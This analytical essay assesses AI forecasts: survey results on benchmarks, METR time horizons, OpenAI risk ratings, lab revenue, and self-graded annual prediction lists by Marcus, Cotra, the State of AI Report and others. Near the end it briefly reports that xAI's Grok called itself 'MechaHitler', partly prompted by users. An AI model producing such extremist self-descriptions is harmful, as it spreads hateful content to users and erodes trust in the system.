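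Faulty questions may also have held scores down. Epoch AI doubted this because earlier analyses had estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty, and the many models it had tested had together solved 87% of the benchmark. OpenAI's later audit makes it more plausible. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems, which models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. Models must have passed some of these tests, because otherwise their combined total could not have exceeded about 84%. Even so, the faulty tests could have made it hard for any single model to reach the median forecast of 88%.

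The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports a similar miss. *AI 2027*, a scenario by some of the same people, predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score at that point was 74.5%. The AI Futures Project also helped write the survey, so this miss adds little independent evidence about forecasters in general.

Some respondents saw OSWorld mainly as an engineering problem that developers could solve with enough effort, while others saw it as a test of visual skills that language models lacked. The second group overrated the obstacle, because models could do many of the tasks without using the graphical interface. The outcome is almost identical to the 72.4% that computer science students had scored, but the two figures aren't comparable, because a major update in July 2025 changed most of the tasks and about a tenth of the tasks rely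 on live web pages.

Respondents could add an 80% interval to each forecast, and between 111 and 149 people gave a usable one on each numerical question. On the five benchmarks, the share of intervals that contained the outcome ranged from 70.0% for Cybench to 87.0% for SWE-bench Verified and averaged 81%, very close to the intended 80%. However, all the intervals for one benchmark depend on the same outcome, so the nearly 700 intervals test calibration on only five related events. The figure for OSWorld may also be too high, because Epoch AI raised that benchmark's outcome from 66.3% after publishing its analysis.

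### Risk ratings and revenue

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were.

| Rating | Change in question | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |
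| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |

Many respondents doubted, probably correctly, that a model could devise a truly new weapon. But the high rating also applied to a model that gave novices meaningful help with a known weapon, and Epoch AI judges that GPT-5.2 met that condition.

The three resolved questions give a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. The score would have been 0.14 without the weapons question, which the organisers had expected in May 2025 to leave unresolved because OpenAI had rewritten its rating system that April. With so few questions, the judges' decision to resolve that one affects the score more than the respondents' skill does.

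The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue times 12) of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's baseline of $4.7 billion, which used an August figure for OpenAI. A better estimate for the end of 2024 was $6.4 billion. Applying the respondents' 3.4-fold growth to that figure gives $21.8 billion, which removes nearly half the error on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold. Only 57.7% of the respondents' 80% intervals contained the outcome, the lowest share in the survey.

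Respondents, however, overestimated public concern about technology. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Their benchmark forecasts were better, possibly because benchmarks had more past data to extrapolate from.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, made much the same error on revenue. On 13 December 2024, a week before OpenAI announced o3, she registered a forecast of about $17 billion. She first blamed the error on misreading the question as asking for total revenue during 2025, which was close to $17 billion. She then realised that she had multiplied the survey's baseline by a growth factor, so she would have given the same answer if she had read the question correctly.

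Cotra had also overestimated scores on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, where o3 exceeded her forecast almost immediately. Both errors surprised her, because the usual view is that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate how useful AI will be. She notes that the Cybench result covers only 39 of the 40 tasks, of which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32. Counting the missing task as a failure would lower the score from 82% to 80% and barely change the median forecaster's error.

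### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

AI Digest's respondents were volunteers, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute chose the members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel began in 2025, and its members will receive new questions every month for three years. They include leading AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, and a sample of the public answers the same questions. By May 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters had answered both the first and eighth rounds, which makes it possible to see whether individuals changed their minds.

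The panel's questions can still cause confusion. Forecasting Research Institute revised its report and the post *Introducing LEAP* after readers found an error in how one question was presented, according to the comments under the post. The question asked panelists to predict how the panel would later judge AI progress, rather than how likely they thought each outcome was.

The fourth round, from 20 November to 20 December 2025, included a question about LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the round closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, reaching the median forecast for 2030 about five years early. The best score for 2026 will therefore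 be at least 33%, though the final figure won't be known until the year ends.

The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A reader objected in the comments that the hard set has only 15 problems, so a score of 33% is five correct answers. When the institute asked the question, each of the top four models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three. By this count, GPT-5.2 added only two problems to those AI systems had already solved.

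The objection is a good reason not to read 33% as a fivefold gain in ability. The forecast was still wrong, because the question was about the best single model, and a model that can solve all the problems its rivals solved separately is an improvement. The score could also be partly due to luck. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more of 15 problems about 5% of the time. If four such models took the test independently, there is about an 18% chance that at least one would do so. A forecast of the record on a very short test should therefore be higher than a forecast of a typical strong model's score.

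### METR's time horizon

The eighth round asked about METR's time horizon. To measure it, METR first estimates how long each task in its collection, mostly software work, takes a human expert. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the model succeeds four times in five. Setting the formula equal to 0.8 gives

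80% horizon = h × 4^(−1/β).

A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026) puts the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and its 80% horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes. If the 50% horizon h is exactly 16 hours, β is about 0.84. A forecast that "AI will handle a day's work by December" could therefore be right at a 50% success rate but wrong at 80%.

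When the round opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how long it would be by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the round closed, METR added Mythos Preview to its chart with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This was above the public's median and less than half an hour below the other two.

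A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months, roughly the average from 2019 to 2025. A doubling time of four months, closer to the recent trend, would have given a forecast of about 6.4 hours. The median expert seems to have relied on the long-run trend, or at least arrived at the same number. The forecasts could still prove accurate if no model improves much on Mythos Preview's figure, so any judgment of them is provisional until December.

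On 14 January 2026, Cotra published a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. The longest at the time was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, but she set her median higher because recent growth might be faster than that trend. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was about 40.

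In February METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra, who by then worked at METR, decided that her forecast was much too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had only 19 tasks longer than eight hours and had guessed many of their human completion times instead of measuring them. Cotra gave more weight to Opus 4.6 having solved 14 of the 19 at least once.

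The measure may become less meaningful as horizons grow. A team can split a month-long software project into parts, which wouldn't be useful for an hour of debugging. If most long projects are collections of shorter ones, an AI system that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might manage projects of almost any length, and its measured horizon could rise suddenly. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well could take two months and people work better when they understand the whole.

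METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Cotra may well be right that 24 hours was too low, but METR might not be able to confirm it by the deadline.

### The forecasts for 2026 so far

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated their survey for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. The new survey covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and uplift (how much AI speeds up its users' work). Manifold, a play-money prediction market, has markets that copy several of the questions, but their prices reflect the expectations of traders, not of survey respondents. The table adds some of Cotra's January forecasts. All its values are provisional as of 7 October 2026.

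| Indicator at the end of 2026 | Forecast | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | Cotra: 24 hours | At least 16 hours, in May |
| Doubling time of that horizon | Manifold traders in March: about 3.9 months | 3.7 months, after Opus 4.6 in February |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Cotra: 169; Manifold traders in April: about 174 | 167, in September |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Cotra: $110 billion a year | About $135 billion, if press reports are right |
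| Americans who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI, minus those who see more drawbacks | Manifold traders: about −14 points | Depends on the last YouGov poll of 2026 |

The traders' figures are medians calculated from the market prices. Traders on Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* quoted the survey's method. It takes the models that set records in the 12 months up to the latest record and fits a straight line to the natural logarithm of their time horizons. If the line rises by b a month, the doubling time is ln 2 / b months.

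The line uses every record, so the doubling time doesn't depend only on the final horizon. Suppose records arrive every three months and rise from 5 to 20 hours over a year. If each record is longer than the last by the same factor, the doubling time is six months. If the records are 5, 5.5, 6, 6.5 and then 20 hours, it is 7.1 months. The method reduces the influence of one lucky measurement, but it also gives less weight to a real jump late in the year.

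In March the traders put the chance of a doubling time under three months at 18%. One trader calculated that this would require a horizon of about 85 hours by late November, far beyond what METR's tasks can measure. The rules allow a comparable new set of tasks to replace the old one. They also let the judge, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, count a model released in 2026 even if METR tests it after the year ends. Both rules make it more likely that the question can be answered, but they leave a lot to his judgement.

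AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives two reasons why the group now expects a shorter doubling time. METR's revised tests showed faster growth than the old ones, and newer models had kept up the fast pace seen since 2024. The first reason is weaker evidence of acceleration than the second because the faster growth is partly due to the change in tests.

Prices on Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* implied about a 28% chance that the final score would be below 170. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a score of 167 for that model, so with three months left in the year the record is below Cotra's median and further below the traders' median. Another leading model could change this quickly, and Epoch AI may revise the scores before the end of the year.

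Revenue may again be higher than expected. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) gives a figure for the end of July, and Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) relies on unnamed sources. If both are right, the two companies alone have passed Cotra's median but are well within her 20th-to-80th percentile range of $60 billion to $300 billion. The total mixes two accounting methods. When customers buy through a cloud platform, OpenAI counts only the share it receives while Anthropic counts the full price, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). The survey's judge will have to decide whether to adjust for this.

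The answer to the public-opinion question depends heavily on which poll the judge uses. Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks* uses YouGov polling, and its prices implied about an 85% chance that more Americans would see drawbacks than benefits. Cotra predicted that optimists would outnumber pessimists by four points, but her forecast was for a different poll with different questions, so the two forecasts don't necessarily conflict.

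Uplift would most directly show whether coding tools are useful, but it is hard to measure. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, gives uplift more weight than time horizons or revenue in forecasting when AI will automate coding, but acknowledges that time horizons are easier to measure.

In January, Cotra had also made ten predictions about practical tasks. In each of five areas, she named one task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of 2026, and a harder one with about a 20% chance. She reviewed the predictions in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), with verdicts as of 13 August.

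| Area | Easier task (80%) | Verdict | Harder task (20%) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | Not done |
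| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably done | Make an excellent long story game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

Cotra's prediction about a mathematics paper was ambiguous, even though it named a concrete product. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs or counterexamples that software could check, but several people told Cotra that the agents couldn't explain the work well enough to write the paper. She considers the prediction beaten "in spirit" because she had mainly been thinking of the mathematics.

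The number of completed tasks gives little support for Cotra's conclusion that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her January probabilities imply that AI would have completed about 3.1 of the easier tasks and 0.6 of the harder ones by 13 August, assuming each task had the same chance of being completed each day. She counted three easier tasks, including the probable one, and arguably one harder task, for a total of four compared with the expected 3.7.

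Cotra's estimate also accounts for how early and how decisively AI systems succeeded at some tasks, which a simple count ignores. For example, several had perfect scores at the Olympiad in July, although none had solved the hardest problem in 2025. But she graded the predictions with help from Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the AI models she was forecasting about, and their answers on the birthday party differed. Fable's answer was that an AI system had probably organised one without anyone documenting it, while Sol's was that this probably hadn't happened yet. Cotra leaned towards Sol's answer but didn't settle the question.

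## Annual prediction lists graded by their authors

Many people who write about AI publish a list of predictions every year and grade it themselves about twelve months later. Rodney Brooks's scorecards instead return each January to the same predictions from 2018. Unlike survey respondents, people who write these lists choose the questions, seldom give probabilities, and decide which predictions came true. Many report a hit rate, the share of predictions they count as correct.

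### The State of AI Report

The State of AI Report has published between six and ten predictions a year since 2018. Its authors grade each one a hit, a partial or a miss and give a one-line reason. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partials and 23 were misses. The hit rate is 48% if only full hits count, 57% if a partial counts as half a hit, and 67% if it counts as a full hit. In July 2026, before the latest grading, full hits made up 53% (31 of 59).

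One successful prediction from the 2024 list was that an open-source alternative to OpenAI's reasoning model o1 would surpass it across a range of reasoning benchmarks. Within three months, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1 and reported higher scores than o1's on two mathematics tests and SWE-bench Verified. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* (2026) calls this its most difficult successful prediction, but a commentator who reviewed the list in 2025 called it an easy one. Nobody can settle that disagreement now, because the authors didn't say in 2024 how likely they thought the prediction was to come true.

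One capability prediction on the 2023 list was that self-improving AI agents would "crush" the state of the art in a complex environment, such as a big-budget video game, tool use or science. The authors marked it wrong, though they could have found an impressive agent in one of those three areas and called the prediction correct.

The State of AI Report graded some of its other predictions more generously. In 2021 it predicted that small image-recognition models would match the best accuracy on the ImageNet test, 90.88%, with a tenth of the top model's 2.44 billion parameters. It counted this as a hit because of Google's MaxViT, which met neither condition, scoring 89.53% with 475 million parameters, about a fifth. The report claims never to edit a prediction after publication, but according to a note on its scorecard, the 2024 edition broadened a prediction about an AI company acquiring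 a chip firm to "acquires or builds", and this was also counted as a hit. A forecast that opposition to data centres would sway the November 2026 elections received half credit a month before the vote.

Counting the first two of these as misses would lower the strict hit rate only from 48% to 45%. Some readers think the authors grade themselves too harshly. One wrote that the authors could have claimed seven or eight out of ten for the 2024 list instead of five.

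The authors conclude from their July analysis that they predict technology and the companies building it better than they predict governments and dealmakers. With half credit for partly correct forecasts, they scored 75% on industry, 63% on research, and 38% on both geopolitics and investment. But geopolitics and investment had only four forecasts each, so one more hit in place of a miss would have raised either score to 63%, the same as for research.

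Many of the failed predictions were right about the direction but too early. In 2018 the authors predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. They marked this wrong in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. A forecaster using the list to plan a single year would still have been misled.

### Opposite predictions, both marked correct

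Marcus counts all seven of his main predictions for 2024 as correct, with a "possible asterisk" for OpenAI's o3, which was still unreleased. In a post from March 2024, he had predicted:

1. seven to ten models at GPT-4's level;
2. no massive advance ("no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5");
3. price wars;
4. very little lasting advantage for any company;
5. no robust solution to hallucinations;
6. modest lasting adoption by companies;
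7. modest profits, split seven to ten ways.

A field roboticist had made nearly the opposite of the second prediction. *My AI Predictions 2023 − 2026* (2023) forecast that "GPT-5 or equivalent" would come out in 2024 and be as big a jump over GPT-4 as GPT-4 was over GPT-3.5. The roboticist later marked this "mostly true", judging by benchmark scores, including those of the unreleased o3. Marcus judged by what OpenAI was willing to call GPT-5 and by whether a released model had made a leap in all areas. Both readings are defensible, so both authors could count their predictions for the same year as correct.

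The roboticist wrote the list in October 2023 to help choose what to work on, and gave each guess a 40% to 70% chance of being right. In a first review 15 months later, the roboticist counted 13 predictions as true or mostly true, six as false or mostly false, and three as debatable. One debatable prediction was that models could do "pretty much any task" with human guidance but would still sometimes get things wrong. The roboticist now considered this too vague to measure.

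Eight of the 22 predictions covered only the last three months of 2023, and the roboticist admits that most of those were trivial. Six of the eight came true. Of the 14 predictions for 2024, seven came true, five were false and two were debatable. If debatable predictions are excluded, the hit rate is 68% for the whole list and 58% for 2024 alone. The 2024 figure is a better guide to year-ahead forecasting and falls within the stated range of 40% to 70%.

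A second review, a year later, counted six of the ten predictions for 2025 as true, but only three of those as non-trivial. It also found that three of the false predictions for 2024 had come true in 2025. The roboticist had been too optimistic about robots and had expected models to keep learning after their release, which hadn't happened. The list's largest failure was omitting reasoning models, which became the main source of progress a year after its publication. The counts don't reflect this omission because grading covers only what an author thought to predict, so a list can have a good hit rate while missing the most important development of the period.

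Marcus made 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 and counts 16 as correct. In nine of them, he predicted that an existing condition would "continue", such as unreliable models, copyright lawsuits or weak American regulation. In others, he ruled out dramatic events, such as the arrival of human-level AI or the replacement of a tenth of the workforce. These predictions had some substance, since Musk had expected AI to pass human level that year. But nearly all of the 17 could have come true whether AI progressed rapidly or not at all.

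The count leaves out eight predictions that Marcus made with medium or low confidence. One was that valuations of major AI companies could well start to fall in 2025, but OpenAI's rose from $300 billion in the spring to $500 billion by October. Sorting predictions by confidence is still more informative than giving no confidence levels, and Marcus does admit errors. In his review of 2024, he wrote that he had been "flat out wrong about investors" because he had doubted that OpenAI would get another large round of funding.

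### Inverting a prediction

Marcus asked one of his critics to grade the 2024 list. The critic wrote the opposite of each prediction and judged which version fitted the year better. By this test Marcus scored 3.25 out of seven, although the critic accepted that a fair judge might give him four or even five.

The opposite of Marcus's prediction of "seven to ten GPT-4-level models" is "fewer than seven, or more than ten". The critic used training compute as a rough measure of a model's level and counted more than 20 such models from over ten companies, so the opposite prediction fitted better. Marcus got 0.35 of a point for being moderately wrong. He replied that his number was too low, but that very few such models existed when he made the prediction and people were surprised to hear they would become widespread.

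The critic gave Marcus no credit for predicting "no massive advance." The critic thought the opposite was obviously true, because reasoning models had arrived and OpenAI had published o3's results before the year ended. Marcus objected that almost everyone had expected GPT-5 soon. He had explicitly named that model as a yardstick, and it had not appeared.

Inversion helps expose predictions that an author could defend whatever happened. If the opposite of a prediction fits the year about as well as the prediction does, the prediction is too loosely worded to earn credit. Inversion also holds an author to both ends of a range. But it is harsh on narrow ranges, since a forecast of seven to ten fails whether the result is 11 or 40. Someone also has to decide what counts as the opposite. The critic inverted the general claim about a massive advance, while Marcus wanted to be judged on the words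 in brackets.

The inversion test also doesn't measure how surprising a prediction was when its author made it. In January 2024 a prediction market put the chance of GPT-5 appearing before 2025 at 76%. Anyone who said flatly that it wouldn't appear was taking a risk and deserves credit for being right. Marcus weakened his claim by adding "or disappointing GPT-5", which would have let him argue that he was right even if the model had come out. "No robust solution to hallucinations" passes the test easily, but that doesn't show whether the outcome was hard to predict.

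### The Marcus-Brundage tasks

In December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, that was meant to be harder to argue about. Marcus and Brundage agreed on ten tasks:

1. follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists, and summarise it accurately;
2. do the same for a new novel;
3. write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations;
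4. learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it;
5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
6. write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description;
7. write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize;
8. write screenplays good enough for an Oscar;
9. make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize;
10. turn published mathematical proofs into a form that software can check.

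Brundage wins if AI systems can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, which would have to include at least one of the three prize-level tasks. A panel chosen by both sides will decide. It may allow some tailoring to each task, but not ten separate systems, and the suggested limit per task is about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. At those odds, the bet favours Brundage only if he is more than about 91% confident of winning (20/22). The stakes therefore imply a probability, which most annual lists lack. The money is partly symbolic, since both men have promised to donate their full stakes whoever wins.

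These criteria are firmer than "reasoning flubs will continue", but some still depend on taste. Judges can count lines of code, but they have no agreed test for "Pulitzer-caliber". The mathematics task had to be revised soon after publication because "arbitrary" proofs could depend on results that nobody had yet put into checkable form. The new version requires success on 20 out of 20 papers that build on existing libraries of formal mathematics.

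Marcus predicted with high confidence that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, and afterwards wrote that perhaps none had been solved. Jessica Taylor agreed with him in *2025 in AI predictions*, but thought AI might pass the reading task. In early 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. That November, 76 forecasters gave him 85%.

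Those forecasts are now out of date. According to *Hurtling through 2026*, Claude Fable finished the game *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours in June 2026. That result and the AI agents' recent mathematical proofs each come close to a task on the list, but neither clearly meets it. The game task requires AI to learn the basics of almost any new game in a few hours, and the mathematics task requires it to convert other people's proofs. The bet remains open, and no panel has ruled on any of the ten tasks.

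### What a hit rate leaves out

A hit rate depends on how hard the predictions were. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives the example of someone who predicts only that the sun will rise tomorrow and is right every time. The State of AI Report makes much the same point about its own record, noting that a forecaster who predicted nothing unusual "would score well and say nothing".

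Suppose one author makes ten predictions of no change, gives each a 90% chance, and nine come true. Another predicts ten events of a kind that happens only 20% of the time, gives each a 60% chance because of what she knows about them, and six happen. The table compares each author's Brier score with the score of someone who knows only how often such predictions usually come true (the base rate).

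| | Safe list | Informative list |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 60% |
| Author's Brier score | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Base rate | 90% | 20% |
| Brier score from stating the base rate | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| Reduction in error | 0% | 40% |

The safe list has the better hit rate and Brier score, but its readers learn nothing they couldn't have learned from the base rate. The other list removes 40% of the error. A grader needs the author's probabilities and a base rate fixed beforehand to make this comparison, and most annual lists have neither.

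The State of AI Report's ten predictions from October 2025 are an exception, because a commentator asked two language models to estimate each one's chances at the time. GPT-5 Pro's probabilities add up to 3.4 expected hits, and Claude Sonnet's to 2.5. The State of AI Report later counted two full hits. Both models' estimates were low because the predictions were bold, so two hits out of ten doesn't necessarily mean a bad year.

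If partials count as failures, GPT-5 Pro's Brier score on the ten predictions is 0.16 and Sonnet's is 0.13. Giving every prediction a 53% chance, the report's hit rate up to then, would have scored 0.27. The past hit rate was therefore a worse guide for these ten than a quick judgement of each one. But ten predictions is a small sample, and the result also depends on how the authors graded some loosely worded ones.

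When an author gives no probabilities, a grader can try to estimate each prediction's difficulty afterwards. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* scores the predictions in Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario separately for correctness and difficulty. Every prediction the grader marked plainly wrong had a difficulty of at least 3, meaning it was more speculative than expert consensus. Scoring difficulty is fairer to bold authors than simply counting correct predictions, but a grader who knows the outcome may struggle to remember how unlikely it once seemed.

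### Predictions collected by someone else

In her yearly reviews, Taylor mostly grades other people's predictions, which avoids a weakness of lists graded by their own writers. When she sees a dated prediction about AI, she sets an email reminder for the day it falls due. Her first collection was *2023 in AI predictions*. In her latest, she grades a dozen predictions about 2025 and judges that nine overestimated what would happen. One forecaster had given a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. Another had expected an AI agent to replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months.

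Marcus' prediction about the ten tasks was the only one she marked fully correct. Her own was wrong in the other direction, and she now says she underestimated the models. In 2023 she had thought that they might learn to solve a particular word puzzle but would still fail on similar ones that people find easy.

Taylor's sample leans towards people who expect a lot from AI, as she acknowledges. When a reader complained that the 2023 collection left out the many people who expected slow progress, she replied that this seemed to her the default view, so such claims stood out less, and she added several. This bias could be large enough to explain her result. If half of all forecasters were too optimistic and half too pessimistic, but the optimists were nine times as likely to post a dated claim, nine out of ten wrong predictions in a collection like hers would be too optimistic. Her verdicts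 are good evidence that readers should discount bold claims on social media, but poor evidence that forecasters in general expect too much. The experts and superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's studies had often expected too little.

### Ranges and rates of progress

The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2024) found a way to detect overconfidence before knowing any of the answers. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, he complained that people hold very confident opinions about AI without remembering what they used to believe. He asked readers for 30 forecasts about 2027 and 2030, many of them as ranges they thought had a 90% chance of containing the answer. One question was what share of human participants the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest.

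Carlini (2025) reported three months later, in *AI forecasting retrospective*, that the ranges for that question were so narrow and so scattered that at least half of them will miss the answer, whatever it turns out to be. Respondents who were unsure could have written "0 to 100". Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question. A single question would have been weaker evidence, because one event can surprise everyone in a well-calibrated group.

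Some of the scatter may come from people interpreting a question differently, for example by thinking of different contests. His respondents were also readers of his website and were forecasting two to five years ahead. AI Digest's respondents, who were forecasting about a year ahead on named benchmarks, gave much more reliable ranges for benchmark scores.

The AI Futures Project used another alternative to the hit rate when it graded *AI 2027*, its scenario from April 2025. For each numerical prediction, it estimated how fast events had moved compared with the scenario, with 1 meaning on schedule and 0.5 meaning half as fast. Overall, it put progress in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, the scenario had a leading company reaching a $500 billion valuation in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached it around October, about six months after publication,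 so progress on that measure was about a third as fast as predicted. A hit-or-miss grade would have counted this as a miss, even though the valuation arrived within the year.

The overall figure depends on how one averages. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule. Averaging over all 15 gives 75%, and their median is 84%. To keep computing power from dominating, the project's authors preferred to average over categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. They published the results of both methods and preferred the less favourable one, so their choice does not appear self-serving.

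They judged most of the scenario's descriptive predictions to be on schedule, but some of those were easy. They say the passage on how companies train models to follow written rules was already true when they published it. They also predicted that the public would see no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 unless users provoked them. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly in response to users' prompts, and the authors left open whether that counts against the prediction.

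Even a precise numerical forecast can be ambiguous if its author published more than one version. The graph of coding time horizons that accompanied *AI 2027* contained an error. Progress on METR's 80% horizon was at 66% of the pace predicted by that graph, but 104% of the pace in a typical run of the model that the graph was supposed to show.
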